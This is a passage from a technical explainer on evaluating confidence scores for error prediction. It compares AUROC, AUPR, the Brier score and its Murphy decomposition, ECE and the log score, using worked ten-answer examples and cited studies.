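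Richardson and colleagues are right that rarity itself doesn't inflate AUROC. The worry about true negatives has some basis, though, because rare positives often come with many easy negatives. Suppose we add ten right answers to Ordering A, all with confidence above 0.95. AUROC rises from 0.714 to 0.882, because the new answers form 30 more correctly ordered pairs. AUPR-Error stays at 0.681, because the system would flag all three errors before reaching any of the new answers. Richardson and colleagues got the same pattern when they added easy negatives to the antibody data, and they point out that the task really had become easier. But padding a test with trivial questions can raise a model's AUROC without making its errors any easier to find in the review queue.

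### Dividing by the base value

AUPR-Error rises when confidence predicts errors better, but also when the model makes more errors. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) illustrates this by comparing single networks with an ensemble of 100 networks on CIFAR-10. The single networks had an average AUPR-Error of 0.482 and an error rate of 8.0%. The ensemble had a lower AUPR-Error of 0.439 and an error rate of 6.2%. However, the ensemble had a higher prediction rejection ratio, which is equivalent to 2 × AUROC − 1, at 0.868 compared with 0.846.

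One possible correction is to divide AUPR-Error by its base value, the error rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that detect faulty tool calls (tool calls are requests a language model sends to outside software). Yeats and colleagues interpret this normalised AUPR as the detector's relative advantage over random guessing. On the CIFAR-10 figures, the ensemble has the higher normalised AUPR, at 7.1 against 6.0 for the single networks.

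Dividing AUPR by the error rate gives every uninformative score a value of about 1, but the value of a perfect score still depends on the error rate. AUPR can't exceed 1, so normalised AUPR can't exceed 1 divided by the error rate. Among the models that Yeats and colleagues tested, granite-3.2-8b got 83.6% of its tool calls right, so a perfect detector of its errors would score 6.1. For watt-tool-70B, which got 91.2% right, a perfect detector would score 11.4, and one with an unremarkable AUPR-Error of 0.54 would score about 6.1, the same as a perfect detector for granite.

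This could affect their comparison of model sizes. Normalised AUPR averaged about 2 points higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. But the highest possible score, calculated from each model's accuracy, is also higher for the larger models, averaging 9.2 compared with 6.9 for the smaller ones. The probes probably worked better on the larger models, since AUROC was higher too, but the gap in normalised AUPR is poor evidence of how much better.

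Scores between the two extremes also shift with the error rate. The table shows two corrections for Ordering A and its two altered versions. "Rescaled" means (AUPR-Error − error rate) / (1 − error rate), which sets uninformative scores to 0 and perfect ones to 1.

| | AUROC | AUPR-Error | Error rate | Divided | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering A | 0.714 | 0.681 | 0.300 | 2.3 | 0.54 |
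| Ten copies of each right answer | 0.714 | 0.408 | 0.041 | 9.9 | 0.38 |
| Ten very confident right answers added | 0.882 | 0.681 | 0.150 | 4.5 | 0.62 |

Duplicating the correct answers doesn't change how well confidence separates them from the errors, yet normalised AUPR more than quadruples and the rescaled version falls by almost a third. Richardson and colleagues found in their simulations that neither of these corrections, nor subtracting the base value, removes the effect of class balance. The effect of the error rate depends on the shape of each classifier's curve, so no single adjustment works for all classifiers. The choice of correction can even change which model scores higher. Rescaling the CIFAR-10 figures gives 0.44 for the single networks and 0.40 for the ensemble, whereas division puts the ensemble ahead.

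In 2015, the computer scientists Peter Flach and Meelis Kull proposed a more thorough correction, which transforms precision and recall themselves before computing the area. Random scores then get 0, but the area has no lower limit, so one very low value can dominate an average. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict where species live, one model had a median score of 0.87 across species but scored −71.6 on its worst species. The benchmark therefore summarises this metric by its median.

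## What does the Brier score measure that the two areas do not?

The Brier score compares the value of each confidence with the outcome, while AUROC and AUPR depend only on the order of the confidence scores. Replacing each confidence c with 0.9 + c/10 makes Ordering A overconfident but preserves the order, so AUROC and AUPR stay the same. The Brier score rises from 0.186 to 0.280. Because it reflects both calibration and discrimination, a single Brier score can be hard to interpret.

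### Two scores with the same name

For error prediction, the Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the correctness label:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum over the N answers of (confidence − correctness label)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The best possible score is 0, and the worst is 1. In Ordering A the ten squared differences add up to 1.8625, so the score is 0.186. The wrong answer at 0.85 contributes 0.7225, almost two fifths of the total.

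We can judge whether 0.186 is good by comparing it with the score of a model whose confidence always equals its accuracy, 0.7. That baseline scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement on the baseline, here 1 − 0.186/0.21, or 0.11. It is 1 for perfect confidence, 0 for the baseline, and negative for anything worse. The overconfident version of Ordering A has a skill score of −0.33.

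The multi-class version is older. Brier defined it for forecasts that give a probability to every possible outcome:

multi-class Brier score = (1/N) × sum over the N cases and all classes of (probability of the class − class label)²

In the multi-class score, the true class is labelled 1 and the others 0, and the score runs from 0 to 2. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. The second score is twice the 0.21 for Ordering A, which has the same three-to-seven split. With two classes, the multi-class score is always double the confidence version, so both rank models the same way.

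With more classes the two versions can disagree. Suppose a three-class classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 0.6:

| Probabilities, chosen class first | True class | Confidence version | Multi-class version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | first | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | first | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | second | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | second | 0.36 | 1.04 |

Only the confidence version tests error prediction directly, because it uses just the confidence and whether the answer was right. The multi-class version also depends on how the classifier spreads the remaining probability, and it penalises a wrong answer less if the true class was a close second. That is reasonable for judging a whole classifier, but a close second doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to accept the answer. The multi-class version also can't be computed from a single verbalised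 confidence when there are more than two classes.

A paper that reports a "Brier score" without saying which version it used can therefore mislead its readers. Some researchers also divide the multi-class score by the number of classes, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes as modern usage. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports both versions for one network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The network's multi-class score was 0.120, which would be 0.012 if divided by ten, and the score for its estimated probabilities of error was 0.053. A reader who saw 0.012 and 0.053 in separate papers might conclude that they came from two networks, one far better than the other.

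A paper can prevent this with a formula or one sentence. *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets* (Shao, Yang and Ren, 2020) prints the formula for the confidence version. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) states that its Brier score compares confidence with correctness and is not the multi-class score.

### Why the true probability gets the best score

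Suppose an answer has a true probability q of being right, and the model states a confidence c. The expected score is then:

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

= c² − 2qc + q

= (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c equals q. The expected score is therefore lowest only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

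Some scores that look sensible are not proper. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If we averaged the absolute differences between confidence and correctness instead of the squared ones, its expected score would be 0.42 at a stated confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a stated confidence of 1. Lower is better, so overstating confidence would improve the score. With squared differences, the expected scores are 0.21 and 0.30, so a stated confidence of 0.7 scores better.

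The last line of the proof also shows that a confidence that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score, whether it is too high or too low. The q(1 − q) term remains even when the probabilities are known perfectly, so Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against treating 0 as the score of a perfect model. If every answer has a 70% chance of being right, the lowest possible expected score is 0.21.

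### Confident errors and the log score

The log score, or negative log-likelihood, is also strictly proper. It charges −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The two scores treat confident errors very differently:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

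One wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes a model's average log score infinite, however good its other confidences are. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, found this happening with a solar flare forecast. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a forecast from Trinity College Dublin, but its log score was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin's. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that under the log score a mistaken zero probability is "an unforgivable sin". Lane also worries that some test labels are wrong. A single mislabelled answer could then dominate the log score, while it can add at most 1/N to the Brier score.

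Researchers often put a floor under the probabilities to keep the log score finite, which the Brier score does not need. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, shows that a log score with a floor of 0.001 is no longer proper, meaning that reporting the true probability does not always give the best expected score. For example, if an answer has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, the floored score gives an expected penalty of 0.0144 for the correct confidence of 0.998, but only 0.0138 for a confidence of 1.

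However, the Brier score can be too lenient about false certainty. *The problem with the Brier score* considers two bad forecasts, 0% and 25%, of an event with a probability of 10%. The 0% forecast gets the better expected score, 0.100 against 0.1125. Likewise, if an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a confidence of 1 scores better than a confidence of 0.75. The Brier score is still proper, and the correct confidence of 0.9 gets the best expected score, 0.09. But properness doesn't determine how two wrong forecasts rank. If a confidence of 1 means that nobody will ever check the answer, the log score seems to rank these two mistakes better, because it puts 0.75 ahead of 1.

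The bounded penalty is an advantage in training, however. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studies rewards that combine one point for a right answer with a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports q as its confidence. With the Brier penalty, the expected reward is q², so an answer more likely to be right always earns more on average. With the log penalty, the expected reward falls as q rises from 0 to about 0.27. On hard questions, the model can then get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is almost certainly wrong, with a confidence near zero, than by giving the answer most likely to be right.

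### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. Group together all the answers that have the same confidence, and compare each group's accuracy with its confidence and with the overall accuracy:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

- miscalibration = average of (group's confidence − group's accuracy)²
- resolution = average of (group's accuracy − overall accuracy)²
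- uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

Both averages weight each group by its share of the answers. Many papers call the first term "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that the formula follows from the proof above. Within a group, the average score is (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Averaging the first term over the groups gives miscalibration. Averaging the second term gives uncertainty minus resolution, because the more the groups differ in accuracy, the less uncertainty remains within them.

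Suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence, and 70 of them are right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Adds to miscalibration | Adds to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0² = 0 | 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.0200 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030 | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045 | 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0245 |
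| Total | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.0075 | 0.0475 |

Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.0075 − 0.0475 + 0.21 = 0.17. The skill score is resolution minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty: (0.0475 − 0.0075) / 0.21 ≈ 0.19.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the terms a more practical meaning. If each confidence is replaced with its group's accuracy, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.35. The Brier score then falls from 0.17 to 0.1625, and this improvement of 0.0075 is the miscalibration. Resolution is the difference between 0.1625 and 0.21, the score of a constant confidence, so it measures how useful the confidences would be after correction. Recalibration can remove miscalibration but can't increase resolution, as the forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert point out.

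Without the decomposition, two very different confidence scores can be hard to tell apart because their Brier scores are similar. The probe that Alves and Vermeersch trained had the highest resolution of any method they tested, 0.064, but its miscalibration was about 0.07. The two terms nearly cancel, so its Brier score was close to the 0.16 that a constant confidence would get. A constant confidence can't distinguish errors from correct answers, but the probe can, and recalibrating it could lower its Brier score to about 0.10.

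Shao and colleagues obtained a starker result with a version of VGG16. They tested it on photographs, half of which had small alterations designed to fool it, and it got 47% right. Its maximum softmax probability ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but its Brier score was 0.461. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.47 would have produced a better score, about 0.25. One recalibration method, Dirichlet calibration, improved the Brier score to 0.220 even though it lowered AUROC to 0.69, because the gain in calibration outweighed the large loss of discrimination.

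### Resolution and discrimination

Resolution and discrimination both measure how confidence relates to correctness. As defined in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), resolution is how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and discrimination is how much confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Bröcker (2014), in *Resolution and discrimination*, argues that a forecast lacks one exactly when it lacks the other, which happens when forecast and outcome are statistically independent.

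AUROC is narrower than discrimination in this sense, because it also depends on higher confidence going with higher accuracy. If the 0.9 and 0.5 groups in the table exchanged their confidences, AUROC would fall from 0.774 to 0.226. Resolution would stay at 0.0475, because the groups' accuracies would not change, and the exchange would show up as miscalibration instead. Similarly, the earlier example in which all the errors have middling confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 but can have the highest possible resolution.

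The decomposition also gives little information when no two answers share a confidence, as Lane points out, and algorithms usually produce confidences that are all different. In Ordering A, for example, every group contains one answer and so has an accuracy of 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, 0.21, and miscalibration equals the Brier score, 0.186.

The usual solution is to put similar confidences into bins, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert explains that they add up to the score obtained by replacing each confidence with its bin's average. The discrepancy is usually small compared with the whole score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which used ten bins, reports discrepancies of up to 0.001 for a probe and 0.003 to 0.006 for verbalised confidence. The discrepancies for verbalised confidence are still large enough to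 matter when the miscalibration is only 0.0075.

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins. Their method merges neighbouring answers only as far as necessary to make accuracy never fall as confidence rises. In Ordering A this produces four groups, with accuracies of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 from the least to the most confident:

| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
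| Ordering A | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.210 | 0.186 |
| After replacing c with 0.9 + c/10 | 0.150 | 0.080 | 0.210 | 0.280 |

The miscalibration term now contains the whole effect of the overconfidence. Because this version of resolution preserves the order of the answers, it stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the confidences, as AUROC does. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that, among entries in a forecasting contest, AUROC was closely associated with this resolution term but only weakly with the overall Brier score. With just ten answers, the 0.080 is surely too optimistic, since the method forms the groups from the same answers it scores.

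### The effect of accuracy

The uncertainty term depends only on how often the model is right, so it is the same for every method tested on the same model and data set. Differences in Brier score between those methods therefore come from miscalibration and resolution. For this reason, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares Brier scores only within a single model and data set, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) leaves the term out when comparing several kinds of self-assessment by the same model on the same tasks.

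The term can determine which of two models gets the better Brier score. The model with 100 answers scores 0.17, and its confidence separates a group of answers that is 90% right from one that is 35% right. A second model that is right 90% of the time and has a confidence of 0.9 on every answer would score 0.09, which is much better, even though its confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong. The skill scores reverse the ranking, with 0.19 for the first model and 0 for the second.

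The confidence version can also give a good score to an inaccurate model. A third model that is right only 10% of the time and always states 0.1 would also score 0.09, because uncertainty is highest at 50% accuracy and falls equally on either side. The model's answers are usually wrong, so it is easy to predict whether each one is correct, and the score is low.

For the same reason, a low Brier score doesn't prove good calibration. Hoessly lists the belief that it does as another misconception. A model that is right 98% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer scores 0.02, while a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time and always assigns 70% confidence scores 0.21. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) concludes that the Brier score supports only relative judgments of calibration, since it mixes calibration with discrimination.

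Siegert considers the overall average a poor reference for the skill score whenever a better simple forecast is available. For example, if a test mixed an easy data set with a hard one, a confidence that only identified the data set would earn a positive skill score against the overall average, even though it couldn't pick out errors within either set. Using each data set's own accuracy as the reference would remove that advantage.

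### Comparison with ECE

ECE uses the same gaps between confidence and accuracy as the miscalibration term, but averages their absolute sizes instead of their squares. For the 100 answers, it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06. ECE has no resolution term, so a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy has a perfect ECE of 0, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Its Brier score is the full uncertainty term. Because of this weakness in ECE, *CALIBER* (2026) reports it together with AUROC and the Brier score.

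ECE also depends on the bins. If all of Ordering A goes into one bin, ECE is the difference between the average confidence and the accuracy, 0.725 − 0.70 = 0.025. ECE rises to 0.165 with five bins of two neighbouring answers each, and to 0.365 with ten bins of one answer each. Real tests have many more answers, and their ECE varies less with the bins, but Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning from a review that an analyst can "fudge results" through the choice of bins. The Brier score doesn't need bins, although its decomposition may.

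ECE is still easier to explain than the Brier score. An ECE of 0.06 means that confidence and accuracy differ by six percentage points on average, whereas a Brier score of 0.17 has no such direct interpretation.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Many useful confidence scores are not probabilities. One is entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes and ranges from 0 to about 2.3 for ten classes. Another is the distance between a new input and typical training examples. AUROC and AUPR can be computed directly from either score, with the sign reversed so that higher means more likely to be right. The Brier score requires a probability, so someone must first fit a function that converts the score into one. The fitting requires labelled examples from outside the test set, because a function fitted to the test answers would look better calibrated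 than it is.

Gogulapati used logistic regression to fit two such functions on 1,000 separate images. One combined maximum softmax probability with entropy, and the other also included a distance. The resulting Brier scores depend on the fitted function as much as on the signals it combines, so a poor score might only mean that the function had the wrong shape.

The two functions had nearly equal Brier scores on the test images, 0.0533 without the distance and 0.0535 with it. Both were better than the 0.0658 that the constant would have scored. But adding the distance lowered AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Among the 5,000 predictions with the highest confidence under each function, there were 8 errors without the distance and 34 with it. Among the top 9,000, the counts were almost the same, 282 and 286.

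The distance therefore performed worse mainly among predictions that were very likely to be right under either function. An error rate of 0.7% instead of 0.2% in that half of the data produces many misordered pairs, and AUROC gives each of them full weight. The same change barely affects the Brier score, because both rates are close to zero and the score depends on squared differences between probabilities.

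## When do the three metrics give different verdicts?

The two confidence functions that Gogulapati fitted had almost the same Brier score but clearly different AUROCs. Disagreements like this can help identify what is wrong with the confidence scores, because each metric responds to different faults. Four altered versions of Ordering A, each with one main fault, illustrate how the metrics disagree.

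Two of the versions keep the same ten confidences and the same number of errors, but move the errors. Ordering B puts all three errors in the middle, at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Ordering C moves the most confident error from 0.85 to the top and shifts the two right answers that were above it down one place.

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
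| Ordering A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordering B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordering C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The other two versions keep the labels of Ordering A and change the confidences. One replaces each confidence c with 0.9 + c/10, and the other sets every confidence to 0.7.

| | AUROC | AUPR-Error | AUPR-Success | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
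| Ordering A | 0.714 | 0.681 | 0.860 | 0.186 |
| Squeezed to 0.9 + c/10 | 0.714 | 0.681 | 0.860 | 0.280 |
| Every answer at 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.210 |
| Ordering B | 0.714 | 0.478 | 0.910 | 0.186 |
| Ordering C | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.741 | 0.206 |

### A wrong scale or a missing signal

The constant 0.7 has a lower, and so better, Brier score than the squeezed confidences (0.210 against 0.280), but AUROC and both AUPRs favour the squeezed confidences. The constant is useless for sorting answers, since any threshold accepts all ten or none.

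Undoing the squeeze on the confidences brings the Brier score back to 0.186 without changing their order. Rescaling cannot improve the constant confidence of 0.7, because any function of 0.7 is another constant, and 0.7 already gives the lowest Brier score of any constant for a model that is right 70% of the time.

The Brier score alone doesn't show which of these faults a model has. If the model stated 0.95 for every answer instead of 0.7, its Brier score would be about 0.27, nearly as bad as with the squeezed confidences, but recalibration could lower it only to 0.21. ECE doesn't show whether the signal is missing either, since stating 0.7 for every answer would give a perfect ECE of 0.

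The solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared include a milder version of the same conflict. Flares occurred on about 30% of the 577 days, so the uncertainty term, 0.211, is almost the same as in Ordering A. The Korean forecast had the better Brier score, but the forecast from Dublin had the better resolution:

| | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score after recalibration |
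|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean forecast | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
| Dublin forecast | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The last column, uncertainty minus resolution, is somewhat too low for both forecasts because the recalibration uses the same days as the test. Still, the Dublin forecast is probably the better choice for users who can recalibrate, while those who must use the probabilities as issued have a reason to prefer the Korean one.

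A method can also improve one metric without improving another. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) estimated, while a language model was still reasoning, whether its final answer would be right. They found that tracking a single confidence signal often improved the Brier score without improving AUROC.

### Errors in the middle of the ranking

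Orderings A and B have the same AUROC because both have 15 of 21 pairs in the correct order. In Ordering B, each of the three errors has five right answers above it.

In B, AUPR-Error falls to 0.478 while AUPR-Success rises to 0.910. AUPR-Error falls because the two least confident answers are right, so a reviewer who starts at that end gets two false alarms before finding an error. Its value is barely above 0.45, the average for random orderings of ten answers. AUPR-Success rises because the five most confident answers are all right. Both changes occur because AUPR puts extra weight on one end of the ranking, as McDermott and colleagues proved.

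The better ordering depends on how many answers the user can review. The three least confident answers include two errors in A and one in B, while the five least confident include two in A and all three in B. A user with little time for review would want A, and one who can check half of the answers would want B.

Saito and Rehmsmeier built a similar tie in AUROC into their simulation. One classifier spread the positives evenly over the score range and bunched the negatives near the bottom. The other bunched the positives near the top and spread the negatives evenly. The first had the higher AUPR, but swapping the classes and reversing the scores turns either classifier into the other. The classifier that is better at finding errors early is therefore worse at finding right answers early, so AUPR-Error and AUPR-Success can rank the two classifiers in opposite orders.

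### Why the Brier score also ties

It may seem odd that the Brier score is also the same for A and B, since it depends on the values of the confidences and A has an error at 0.85. The reason is that the confidences are evenly spaced. A correctness label is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and the Brier score expands to:

Brier score = (1/N) × (sum of all squared confidences − 2 × sum of the right answers' confidences + number of right answers)

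Moving the errors around can change only the middle term. If we number the answers from 1 for the least confident to 10 for the most confident, each confidence is 0.45 + 0.05 × rank. The middle term therefore depends only on the sum of the right answers' ranks, which also determines AUROC. That sum is 43 in both orderings. For any arrangement of seven right and three wrong answers on these ten confidences, we get:

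Brier score ≈ 0.336 − 0.21 × AUROC

Each correctly ordered pair lowers the Brier score by 0.01. Ordering C has 13 such pairs, two fewer than A, so its Brier score is 0.02 higher. With 12 pairs or fewer, the Brier score would be worse than the constant's 0.21, even though ordering 12 of 21 pairs correctly is still better than chance.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves the general result for large test sets whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1:

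Brier score = 1/3 + accuracy × error rate × (1 − 2 × AUROC)

AUROC can be seen as a kind of Brier score calculated as if the confidences were evenly spaced. The formula linking the two is only approximate for small samples. In a worked example in *Technical Note* (2011), it gives a Brier score of 0.203, while the actual score is 0.205.

The tie disappears when the confidences are unevenly spaced. Squaring every confidence in A and B does not change either ranking or either AUROC, but the Brier score becomes 0.216 for A and 0.204 for B. The squared confidences are further apart at the high end, so the error near the top of A now counts more. Few real confidence scores are evenly spaced, so exact ties like this are unusual.

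Two sets of confidences can have the same Brier score but suit different thresholds for accepting an answer. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend checking for this with a Murphy diagram, which plots the average penalty at each threshold θ. The penalty is 2θ for each wrong answer accepted and 2(1 − θ) for each right answer flagged. A high θ is appropriate when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than checking a right one. The area under the curve is the Brier score.

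A's curve is 0.2 below B's for thresholds between 0.50 and 0.65, and 0.2 above it between 0.70 and 0.85. These ranges are equally wide and the curves coincide elsewhere, so the areas under them are equal. But a user who needs to be at least 80% sure before accepting an answer should choose B, because with A they would accept the error at 0.85.

### A very confident error

Ordering C lowers all three ranking scores and worsens the Brier score, so the metrics agree that it is worse than A. They disagree about how much worse. One way to compare them is to ask how much of A's advantage over an uninformative confidence is lost:

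| | Advantage in A | Advantage in C | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPR-Error | 0.381 | 0.356 | 7% |
| AUROC | 0.214 | 0.119 | 44% |
| AUPR-Success | 0.160 | 0.041 | 75% |
| Brier score | 0.024 | 0.004 | 84% |

A very confident error again hardly affects AUPR-Error. AUPR-Success is now 0.741, slightly below the average of 0.76 for random orderings of ten answers, because the first answer accepted is wrong.

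Raising the confidence of the error from 0.85 to 0.95 increases its Brier penalty from 0.7225 to 0.9025, which accounts for nine tenths of the change in the Brier score. The rest comes from the two right answers whose confidence fell. These losses look large partly because one answer is a tenth of the data. In a test with 10,000 answers, a single confident error could raise the Brier score by at most 0.0001, so it would not be noticeable in any summary score.

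### When a conflict is possible

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that, for a fixed set of labels, one score's ROC curve is on or above another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. AUROC and AUPR can therefore rank two confidence scores in opposite orders only if the ROC curves cross.

The ROC curve for A is never below the curve for C, so A scores better than C on every ranking metric. The curves for A and B cross. B's curve is higher at first because B accepts five right answers before any error, and A's is higher once a third of the errors have been accepted.

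AUROC and AUPR can disagree sharply when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPR of 0.514, while another has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPR of only 0.038. The first ranking places more than half of the positives near the top. If the positives were a model's errors, a reviewer with time to check 20 answers would find far more of them with that ranking.

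The Brier score can conflict with the ranking metrics even when the ROC curves don't cross, but only if at least one of the confidence scores is miscalibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as often as their Murphy curves do. If one calibrated forecast has the higher ROC curve throughout, it also has the lower Murphy curve throughout, and therefore the better Brier score. So if a confidence score has the higher ROC curve throughout but the worse Brier score, its calibration is the first thing to check.

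### Diagnosing a pattern of scores

Real data has no Ordering A as a reference, so the scores have to be compared with their base values, and preferably also with the scores that another confidence measure gets for the same answers.

| Pattern of scores | Likely fault | Plot to check | What the plot should look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC and both AUPRs well above their base values, Brier skill score low or negative | Wrong scale | Reliability diagram | Accuracy rises with confidence, but far from the diagonal |
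| AUROC near 0.5, both AUPRs near their base values, Brier skill score zero or negative | No signal | Accuracy in equal-sized groups, sorted by confidence | Every group is close to the overall accuracy |
| AUPR-Error well above its base value, AUPR-Success close to its own, Brier skill score reduced | Confident errors | Risk-coverage curve | Many errors among the first answers accepted |
| AUROC above 0.5, AUPR-Success well above its base value, AUPR-Error close to its own | Errors in the middle of the ranking | Errors found against answers reviewed | A slow start followed by a steep rise |

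A reliability diagram plots the observed accuracy at each level of confidence. A calibrated score should lie on the diagonal, though limited data always causes some departure. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band that contains 90% of the curves a perfectly calibrated forecast would produce by chance, and treat only departures outside the band as evidence of miscalibration.

One way to check whether confidence carries any signal is to split the answers into equal-sized groups by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with the overall accuracy. Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, did this for ResNet-152, an image classifier that was right on 78.3% of ImageNet photographs. Its most confident group was right 99.5% of the time and its least confident group 21.1%, so its confidence clearly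 carried a signal. If confidence were constant, there would be only one group. This comparison is safer than AUROC for ruling out a signal, because AUROC can be 0.5 even when confidence is informative.

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted answers as the system accepts more of them, starting with the most confident. For Ordering C, the rate starts at 100%, drops to 50% with the second answer, and reaches 14% with the seventh. For Ordering A, it starts at zero and joins the curve for C at the third answer. When answers have tied confidences, their order in the file could create an apparent signal. Gogulapati avoids this by using the expected error rate under a random ordering of the tied answers. If the curve starts high, the errors responsible are usually few enough to read one by one, and some may be right answers that the marking rule rejected.

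The curve for errors in the middle of the ranking shows the share of errors a reviewer finds after checking a given share of the answers. *B-CARE* (2026), which tests ways to find a language model's mistakes in judging whether a text supports or opposes something, reports points on this curve along with AUROC and AUPR. For Ordering B, the curve stays at zero for the first two answers and reaches 100% at the fifth.

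A reliability diagram drawn with Dimitriadis and colleagues' merging method can hide this fault, because the method would combine the five least confident answers in B into one group with 40% accuracy. The same merging smooths the ROC curve and raises its area from 0.714 to 0.857. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the smoothed curve for comparing forecasts, but the dent in the original curve is evidence that the errors are in the middle of the confidence ranking. Grouping the answers in pairs would also reveal these errors, with accuracies of 100%, 0%, 50%, 100% and 100% from least to most confident.

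Real confidence scores can have several of these faults at once. For example, compressing each confidence c in Ordering B to 0.9 + c/10 raises the Brier score to 0.280 but leaves the low AUPR-Error and high AUPR-Success unchanged. Recalibrating on separate data with a strictly increasing function would separate the miscalibration from the ranking fault. The Brier score should improve, while AUPR-Error would stay at 0.478 because the errors would still be in the middle of the ranking.

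## Can the scores of models with different accuracy be compared?

The orderings in the last section all had seven right answers and three wrong ones, so they differed only in confidence. Researchers often want to compare models that also differ in accuracy, for example to find out whether a new training method makes confidence more informative. This is difficult because the correctness labels come from each model's own answers, so models that make different errors are scored against different labels.

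### Making a model worse can raise its AUROC

Suppose the right answer at 0.55 in Ordering A becomes wrong and nothing else changes:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR-Error | AUPR-Success | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering A | 0.70 | 0.714 | 0.681 | 0.860 | 0.186 | 0.11 |
| With the answer at 0.55 wrong | 0.60 | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.873 | 0.196 | 0.18 |

The model makes one more mistake, but every score except the plain Brier score improves. When the answer with confidence 0.55 was right, it ranked below two errors, which gave two misordered pairs. Now that it is wrong, it ranks below all six remaining right answers, which gives six correctly ordered pairs.

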